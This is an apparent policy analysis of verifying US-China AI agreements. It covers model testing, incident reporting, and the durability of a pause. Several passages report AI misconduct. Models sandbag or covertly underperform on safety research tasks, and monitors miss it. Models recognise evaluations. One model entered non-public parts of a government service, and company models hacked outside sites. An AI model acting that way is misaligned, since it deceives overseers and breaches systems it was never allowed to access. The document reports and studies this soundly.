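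In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses how far this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

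The Anthropic case suggests that sovereignty explains only part of the American preference for discretion. No foreign inspector or court was involved, yet the government still chose case-by-case power over a published rule with a threshold. The case also shows that Washington can take a model off the market quickly, an ability it would need under any agreement to hold back dangerous systems. But an assurance to Beijing that American officials had cleared a model would mean little, because China doesn't know what standard they apply.

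China also reviews models before they reach its public. So each government could test its own companies' models with agreed methods and send the other a short summary of the results. This would require no foreign access, though each would still have to trust the other's testers. It is probably the most demanding exchange the two could begin soon.

### Which model, and how hard did it try?

A test result is useful only if it applies to the model people use. A developer can identify a set of weights with a cryptographic hash. If the tested model and the model in use have the same hash, their weights are the same. Any update to the weights, even a harmless one, changes the hash. The same weights can also perform very differently with better tools, weaker safeguards or more computing time, so a certificate would have to record those settings too.

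The hash does not show whether the state has a stronger model somewhere else. Only monitoring chips and data centres could help detect one.

Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 per cent of attempts, it has a 74 per cent chance of failing all 30 attempts in a test, but a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if an attacker tries 300 times. Better tools or instructions could raise the success rate after the test.

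Even a thorough negative result goes out of date quickly. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models extra starting access. The mistake matters less for the general finding than it would in a treaty dispute, where the accused government would surely cite it in its defence.

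A model may also sandbag, which means hiding an ability during testing. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this at UK AISI in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models. Studying the answers alone didn't work, because the deceptive models imitated weaker ones well. A little more training on the task reliably brought out the hidden ability. But it sometimes improved honest models as well, so the testers couldn't be sure which models had been hiding something.

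This result poses a problem for arms control because the most effective method required permission to retrain the model, which is far more access than inspectors need to ask it questions. A rival's inspectors would especially need that access when they had little trust in the developer.

Test results can mislead developers too. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent in matched tasks presented as capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, and the company didn't find the exact cause. A government could therefore honestly report a test result that is wrong.

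Many models can also tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of test recognition than before.

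Tests of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its supervisors, are the least reliable when a model can recognise tests, because it may behave well only when it detects one. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic by copying real work, but a foreign inspector would then need records of how companies or armed forces use the model. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test and suppress them, but they need access to its weights to do this.

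A model that breaks into a network under fair test conditions clearly has the ability to do so. Tests can therefore establish a danger more firmly than they can rule one out. A rule that required action after a positive result would be easier to apply than one that required proof of safety. But a government could avoid positive results by testing carelessly, so the agreement would also have to specify how hard testers must try.

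### Showing a result without handing over the weights

Two rivals could in principle run a test inside a sealed computer that neither can read:

1. The developer supplies encrypted weights and a hash that identifies them.
2. The other country supplies encrypted test questions and a hash of those.
3. The computer decrypts both internally, runs the test and releases only the verdict.
4. Each side checks that nothing else came out, and keeps the hashes for later comparison.

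Test questions are usually kept secret so that developers can't prepare for them, but some also contain dangerous information. To find out whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, testers need questions from people who know how to build one, and neither government will give those questions to the other. Rivals could agree on a public set for ordinary checks and keep a secret set for sensitive ones.

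Schnabl and colleagues (2025) built a small version of such a system in *Attestable Audits*. They ran standard safety tests on a Llama 3.1 model, using a processor with confidential computing. This shows that the procedure works for an openly available model, but not that the hardware would resist a state intelligence service with physical access. Each country would also have to trust the firm that made the processor. The jointly guarded data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would avoid relying on either country's machines, but nobody has built one yet.

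Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust in the hardware. They let one party convince another that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South and colleagues (2024) used them to show that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score on a test.

The main obstacle is computing time. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion adjustable values in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 answers would take 250 hours. Frontier models are much larger, and an agent may take thousands of steps in a hacking test. Faster methods and more chips will help, but even a perfect proof shows only that certain weights gave certain answers. It can't show that the model tried its best or that the country has no stronger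 model.

The verdicts can also leak secrets. A single pass or fail reveals very little, but 1,000 of them on different skills would show in detail what the model can do. Daley raises the same problem about inspectors who combine many harmless answers. An agreement would therefore need to limit the number of tests as well as their content.

For now, governments that mostly trust each other could plausibly use a secure test to settle a narrow question about a declared model. Such tests are not yet ready to support an agreement in which one country gives up an advantage because the other's model passed.

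### What should the incident channel report?

The United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel for alerts, which don't require either country to test the other's models. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. It has no verification or enforcement and doesn't change the balance of AI power, which helps explain why both countries could accept it.

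Some Americans want more from the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo expects no arms control but thinks the governments could define red lines on issues like AI-enabled hacking and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider even these red lines too much to hope for in the next phase.

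An agreement to share alerts about AI incidents must define which incidents require one. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* suggests alerts for cases such as an autonomous system that malfunctions, frontier model weights that non-state actors steal and spread, or a compromised AI that attacks infrastructure in several countries. Real cases will be less clear. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that patient records had been accessed. If the service had been Chinese, a rule based on unauthorised entry into a government system would have required an alert, while a rule based on threats to national security might not have.

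The US and Chinese governments may not agree on what they are protecting. Lonergan notes that China also judges AI risks by whether they threaten the Communist Party's rule. An AI system that spread embarrassing political material could count as a serious incident in Beijing and as ordinary speech in Washington. A list of concrete events, such as interference with a power grid, would avoid some of this disagreement.

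Experts cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) say an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether they were under attack. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, proposes a military hotline that either government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

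China may not be able to send such a message quickly. Chinese officials refused American calls on the existing military hotline after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman, whom AsiaOne also quotes, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days. Faster equipment won't shorten that wait, so the leaders would have to authorise a few standard messages in advance. A duty officer could then report an unexplained incident before anyone knew its cause.

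Suppose a government rates the harm from admitting an incident, in embarrassment and lost secrets, at 2 points, and the harm from a mistaken retaliation at 50. It should tell its rival about the incident if doing so reduces the chance of mistaken retaliation by more than 4 percentage points. It has much less reason to report something its rival would never notice or blame on it. The incentive is weakest for stolen model weights, because a report might tell the rival's spies that there are stolen weights to find.

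A short alert could describe what a system was doing and how to block it, while leaving out the model's name, design and location. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, likewise thinks cooperation could start with technical information that reveals no sensitive details. The recipient would still have reason to doubt the alert, because a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. An alert would be more believable if the sender also had to help stop the system.

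Harack and colleagues judge that states could not currently verify an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies. They rate the prospect after five years of serious work only as "maybe".

### Cold War notices

The 1963 hotline was useful mainly for explaining actions that the other side could already see. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate.

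In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. The agreement was legally binding, but it did not limit either side's arsenal or provide for inspections. An AI agreement could include both duties without restricting what either country builds.

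The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with more frequent problems. It barred naval crews from simulating attacks on each other's ships, gave them signals to use and provided for regular reviews between the two navies. Those meetings let officers discuss dangerous encounters even when relations between their governments were poor. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend similar talks on AI, modelled on the maritime talks that the American and Chinese militaries have held since 1998. They think such talks last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

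Chernobyl is a closer comparison for an accident that a government would rather hide. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later governments adopted a convention that requires countries to promptly report civilian nuclear accidents that could affect another country's safety. Reports should include details such as the time, place and nature of the accident. Reporting nuclear weapon accidents is voluntary. The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

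The convention works partly because radiation crosses borders and anyone with a detector can measure it. A country hit by a runaway AI system would see the damage but might not be able to tell whose system caused it. An AI accident that stayed inside a laboratory would leave nothing for outsiders to measure, so the developer's government would have to learn of it before it could notify other countries. American and Chinese laws requiring companies to report such accidents to their own governments would improve the channel more than another telephone line would.

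## How long could a verified pause between the United States and China last?

A pause in frontier development is riskier than an agreement to report AI accidents. If one country fails to report an accident, the other can usually carry on as before, but a country that pauses while its rival secretly continues could lose its lead. Each side therefore needs a long enough response window, which is the time it has to notice cheating and react before it is too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause and finds that the window shrinks even while both countries comply.

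### The four payoffs

Gan, an economist, starts with a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume capabilities work.

In the example, each country gets 1 point for surviving. If only one country advances, it also gets all 4 points for control of the technology; otherwise the two split them equally. A catastrophe would wipe out everything, and its probability is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. A country loses 0.8 points by developing AI and 0.2 by pausing.

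| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| This country breaks out and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| This country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret advance in time can restart its own programme, which leaves both with the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because waiting would give that country only 0.6.

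### The two conditions

Monitoring must make cheating unattractive. Suppose it uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the response window is *w* months. A cheater then escapes detection with probability e^(−mw). It gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if it does not, so it does better to comply if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5, or mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

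Gan calls 0.383 the breakout temptation. With a window of 12 months, deterrence needs about 0.032 findings a month.

Both countries must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. Each gains 1.5 points from pausing, and Gan sets the loss from monitoring at 27 points for each finding per month. Neither will therefore accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring can deter cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, each country would lose more from monitoring strong enough to deter cheating than it would gain from the pause.

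Meeting both conditions makes a pause possible but does not guarantee one. If each country expects the other to race, both still will.

### Why the window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, even though it is only six months behind. In Gan's calibration, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer of these remain to pick up as the gap closes.

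Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that began cheating after two years would have four times the research capacity it had at the start. It would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models had not changed.

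The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. At month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each country with 0.7 points, less than it would get from racing. Other assumptions give very different dates.

| Change to the example | Last month in which a pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
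| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power but is still six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a 6-month lead would be decisive | Never |

With cheaper monitoring, the calculation stops at month 31.8. Gan's proposed pause lasts three years, so after that month a cheater could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

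The closer a follower is to the leader, the less time it needs to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could do so in 4.4 months, even at the start of a pause. If the two countries are equally capable, one that secretly advances takes the lead immediately, so a pause works only if a short lead does little harm. Halving the cost of monitoring would let a leader and a follower with equal computing power begin a pause, but the pause might not last long.

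### How far to trust the dates

The payoffs and the monitoring cost are illustrative, as Gan says, and the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The more useful finding is that a pause can become harder to sustain even when neither side has done anything wrong.

Deterrence is also a weak standard. It makes cheating just unattractive enough to put off a government that weighs average outcomes, but a country that tried to break out anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they are willing to pay for. Even if they spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time. A 32 per cent chance of detection falls far short of the "adequate" standard that American officials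 used in the 1970s.

Gan also assumes that the leader has lost its position once the follower passes the level at which the leader paused, which may make the problem look worse than it is. In the same scenario, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full three years, the leader is still the first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It reaches this final milestone at month 39.6. How soon the follower overtakes the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because the follower could use it to disable the leader's defences.

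### Adding the cost of exposed secrets

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it could expose. Those secrets are central to Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare, and a simple extension of Gan's analysis shows how much they could matter.

Suppose each country values the secrets it would expose at 0.3 points. Its gain from the pause falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so it will accept at most 0.044 findings a month. The window must then be at least 8.6 months, and the pause can hold only until about month 12. If the secrets are worth more than about 0.64 points, the countries can't begin the pause. The result is the same if only one of them has such secrets, because both have to agree.

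Secrets learned through inspections could also help a rival cheat. If they raised the value of a breakout from 3.2 to 3.5 points, the temptation would rise to 0.51, the window would have to be at least 9.2 months, and the pause could hold only until about month 10. More monitoring might not help, since it could reveal more secrets. A monitoring method that costs half as much could still shorten the pause if it exposed a data centre's code.

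### Two plans for a longer halt

Both of the most detailed public proposals would last much longer than Gan's example. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, recommends rather than predicts a scenario called "Plan A". In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, from 2030 to 2040. The two countries make a deal in 2029 and later raise a shared limit on AI capability. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

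The other proposal is the 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A deal from 2029, with a full pause from 2035 to 2040 | No end date, with a review every three years |
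| Checks | Each country audits the other's data centres | A joint technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence |
| Response to a serious violation | Destruction of chips if the deal breaks down | Sanctions first, then sabotage or force as a last resort |
| Exit | Chips built up under the deal are at risk | 12 months' notice, and surrender or disabling of large chip clusters |

The plans differ on duration. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the deal to last, so it wants to use the time and then move on. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, cites the end of New START and the short life of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The proposed treaty's drafters think that making superintelligence safe could take decades, and that a five-year pause might not be enough.

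Plan A also has a less political reason for a deadline. Its designers estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the other 1.5 per cent. In Gan's main example, the window is at most 12 months because the follower can secretly run its usual programme. But in Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so even 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would allow research at about 12 per cent of full speed. The AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects.

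Better algorithms would also limit how long the pause could last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, too little for the draft to require monitoring. The draft therefore restricts research as well, even though compliance would be hard to check.

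**Would both countries accept the inspections?** Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might accept Plan A because it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. That same tie gives the United States a reason to refuse. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* acknowledges that the United States would lose much of its lead through the plan's openness about research. On Gan's reasoning, a smaller lead would also leave the United States less time to respond to a breakout. Openness could make cheating easier to spot, but earlier detection would have to save more time than the smaller lead took away.

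Another difficulty is that the monitoring equipment still has to be developed. Astral Codex Ten expects this to take one or two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Yet in the scenario, countries go from early prototypes to near-complete accounting of the world's AI chips in about three years.

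### Who would respond to a violation?

In Gan's model, monitoring never gives a false alarm, and a government that receives a finding can act on it at once. Real governments would first have to agree that there had been a violation. To speed this up, the draft treaty would require an accused country to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's executive council orders an inspection, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

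But the council has to order the inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because its challenge inspections don't need a vote of approval.

A party to the draft treaty could still act alone if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. It could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre after trying sanctions and other pressure, or immediately in an emergency. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind or treat it as a provocation.

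That promise is hard to believe between nuclear powers. The draft's commentary cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iran as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. The threat might deter a small country that stayed outside the treaty, but an American president would take an enormous risk by bombing a Chinese data centre, even if China had signed the treaty.

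Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think rivals could deter each other even without such a treaty. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. This also depends on recognising the bid in time. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of Plan A, contrasts a missile launch, which both sides know they can detect, with a violation that a divided panel of experts must infer. A government might respond too late if it waited for certainty, or attack a rival that had complied if it acted on suspicion.

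If one great power broke the pause, the other would most likely respond as in Gan's model, by restarting its own programme. That would end the pause, and it is a weaker threat if leaders really fear a race. Gan recalculated the example with the scenario's risks, in which racing from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At those odds the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring could deter the trailing country. After about six months, safety research would make a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable, so the pause could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

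### Leaving the agreement

A country could leave the draft treaty under the usual "supreme interests" clause, but it would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would also have to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to council-approved sites abroad or permanently disable them. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

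Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties, but admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that wanted to leave and race would be the least likely to hand over its chips. In Gan's example, by the end of the second year its rival would have less than six months to respond, so the rival couldn't safely wait for the notice period to end.

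Plan A would deter countries from breaking the deal by putting their chips at risk. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo explains that if the deal broke down, the countries could destroy the computing power built up under it. For example, each could hold kill switches for the other's data centres. This would make bombing unnecessary, but a hacker or a false alarm could trigger the switches and shut down services that millions of people use. China has complained about alleged backdoors in Nvidia's chips, so it might also object to openly declared kill switches.

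Without such a mechanism, a failed pause could be worse than no pause. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the chips built during the deal would make a later race much faster. How much danger this adds depends on what would have happened without the deal. The extra speed adds little if an uncontrolled race was almost certain to end in disaster anyway. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept progress slow, the deal could cause the explosion in capability it was meant to prevent.

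Limiting the number of chips would address both this problem and Gan's shrinking window. If neither country's research capacity grew during the pause, the follower would need just as long to catch up in the third year as in the first. Scher and colleagues also considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them. They estimate a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild enough capacity to break out, but they chose to let the chips remain so that people could keep using today's AI.

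## Could the resistance weaken?

A verified pause would need the American and Chinese governments to want one, and neither has proposed it. They could change their minds if a disaster made them more afraid of AI than of each other, if voters and companies demanded limits, or if other countries made it harder to refuse. Some American strategists expect none of this to matter because they think the two countries' aims are too far apart.

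### Would a crisis do it?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress may be possible only after a shock. They think better-designed summits can't help while the main players' interests conflict. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has no incentive to accept a treaty, and China can't let outsiders examine confidential model weights. A crisis, such as an AI-caused financial collapse or an AI system escaping human control, would make inaction more damaging and let leaders act before the usual opponents could block them.

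They think a crisis is most likely to weaken resistance when it has an obvious cause, hurts all the major powers about equally, and occurs in a field that already has trusted experts and working institutions. The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions, but COVID-19 did not, because governments disputed the origin of the virus and the World Health Organization had no enforcement power. WannaCry, a malicious program that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day in 2017, led Britain to reorganise its cyber defences but changed little internationally.

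The table adds several other shocks.

| Shock | What followed | Binding on the great powers? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis (1962) | Hotline and partial test ban (1963) | Yes | Each side's own intelligence |
| Ozone hole (reported 1985) | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Yes | National reports and air measurements |
| Chernobyl (1986) | Conventions on notification and assistance (1986) | Yes, for civilian accidents | No inspectors |
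| September 11 attacks (2001) | Security Council order against terrorist financing (2001) | Yes | A UN committee that reads national reports |
| Financial crisis (2007–08) | Basel III rules for banks (2010) | No | National regulators and peer review |
| WannaCry (2017) | Very little | No | Nobody |
| COVID-19 (2020) | Pandemic Agreement (2025) | The United States took no part | No inspectors |

The Cuban missile crisis is the best historical support for the argument. The superpowers came close to nuclear war in October 1962, and within ten months they had agreed on the hotline and the test ban, after years of fruitless talks about testing. The crisis made both leaders keener on a deal, but it didn't make it any safer to admit the other's inspectors. The dispute over inspections remained unsettled, so the treaty left out underground tests.

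The ozone hole is weaker evidence than it seems that a shock can lead states to accept binding rules. British scientists reported the hole in May 1985, two months after governments signed a general convention to protect the ozone layer. The news alarmed the public, but nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the discovery's role in the 1987 Montreal Protocol talks. The discovery probably mattered more in 1990, when scientists had confirmed the cause and governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely. The United States also had good reason to join the protocol without any shock, since cutting CFCs would have left it better off even if it had acted alone.

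Even the financial crisis, Wilkinson and colleagues' main success case, produced no binding international rule. Basel III sets capital standards for banks, but it has force only where national regulators adopt it, as American and Chinese regulators have. It shows that a shock can lead to common standards, but it is little evidence that a shock would lead powerful states to give up discretion.

Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, the Security Council passed a binding resolution that ordered every country to outlaw the financing of terrorism. The great powers already wanted such a rule, and each could veto any later attempt to enforce it against itself. If terrorists used AI to cause a disaster, the Council might also order all states to keep dangerous models away from such groups. It could do so without requiring inspections of American or Chinese laboratories.

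AI has already had some smaller shocks. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. The companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two leaders responded with a dialogue and an incident channel, neither legally binding.

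A large shock could also make the rivals less willing to cooperate. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States responded by speeding up its missile and space programmes. An AI attack that seemed to come from China would probably have a similar effect, especially if nobody could prove who was responsible. If a crisis permanently ended human control, governments would no longer be able to respond by agreeing on rules.

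Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements now so they can adopt them quickly in an emergency. They cite a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which governments could adopt fairly fast because an American-led draft had been ready for years. This advice is sound, but someone also has to build and test the equipment for monitoring AI before the crisis. Otherwise, frightened leaders will most likely do what Kennedy and Khrushchev did and sign whatever they can check without it.

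### Pressure inside the United States

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* attributes American resistance to domestic politics, arguing that the Trump administration won money and political support from technology executives by promising them free rein. If that is the main reason, the resistance should weaken when the executives change their minds, as several did in 2026.

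On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Center for American Progress quotes Anthropic as wanting "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of three rival laboratories backed the call: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI.

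*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a charge that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Large companies can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than small ones. But Amodei's rules would apply to frontier laboratories, and the waiting period would most hold back whoever had the strongest model. Self-interest is also a weaker explanation for the employees' letter, although many signatories probably own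 shares in their companies.

The appeals have not changed Trump's position. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" that would stifle the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports instead that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The Turkish version would leave room for strict American rules. Under either version, winning over the heads of the leading laboratories was not enough, so their earlier support can't fully explain the administration's resistance.

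*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

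None of these is law, and their main provisions are domestic. They could still make an international promise more believable, because a government can't credibly offer to restrain its companies if it doesn't know what they are doing or can't stop them. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing the American side of a pause, but it has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

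American voters are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent hold that view, while 8 per cent think development is too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares several surveys and cites a September poll in which 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These questions don't measure support for a treaty, because someone can want AI to slow down and still think China would cheat.

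A president could turn that worry into a deal. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) suggested that an AI agreement with China could define Trump's legacy as a peacemaker. Reagan offers a precedent. His record of hostility to the Soviet Union helped reassure conservatives about the 1987 missile treaty, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5.

### Signs of alarm in China

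In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

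China's economic planning agency also promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026).

An essay in a party journal can make it safer for officials and scientists to argue for stricter limits, but it doesn't commit the government to any. Domestic legislation would leave Chinese officials to judge whether Chinese companies complied, as they do now. The leadership also still wants AI adopted quickly. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on AI risks but also, IANS reports, described AI and the digital economy as "the engines of innovation-driven growth". Alarm about AI would matter for an international agreement if it led China to offer foreigners some way of checking its laboratories or data centres.

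### Can other countries raise the price of refusing?

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

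The G20 includes the United States and China, which have both endorsed some form of human control. But it works by consensus and normally makes political commitments, so either country could remove the independent checks or insist on vague wording. Britain isn't planning to bind itself first. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

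Other proposals would start without the two leading powers. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes a coalition of middle powers that would use trade restrictions and other pressure to deter anyone, including a superpower, from building superintelligence. Middle powers have some leverage because the chip supply depends on Dutch machines and South Korean memory.

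In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks efforts like these will fail. He thinks most agreements without the United States "would be a farce" because most frontier models are built there and it controls much of the chip supply. Washington wants little from other countries on AI that it couldn't get through its own laws. Middle powers also depend on American chips and models, and the United States could see their proposals as an attempt to catch up.

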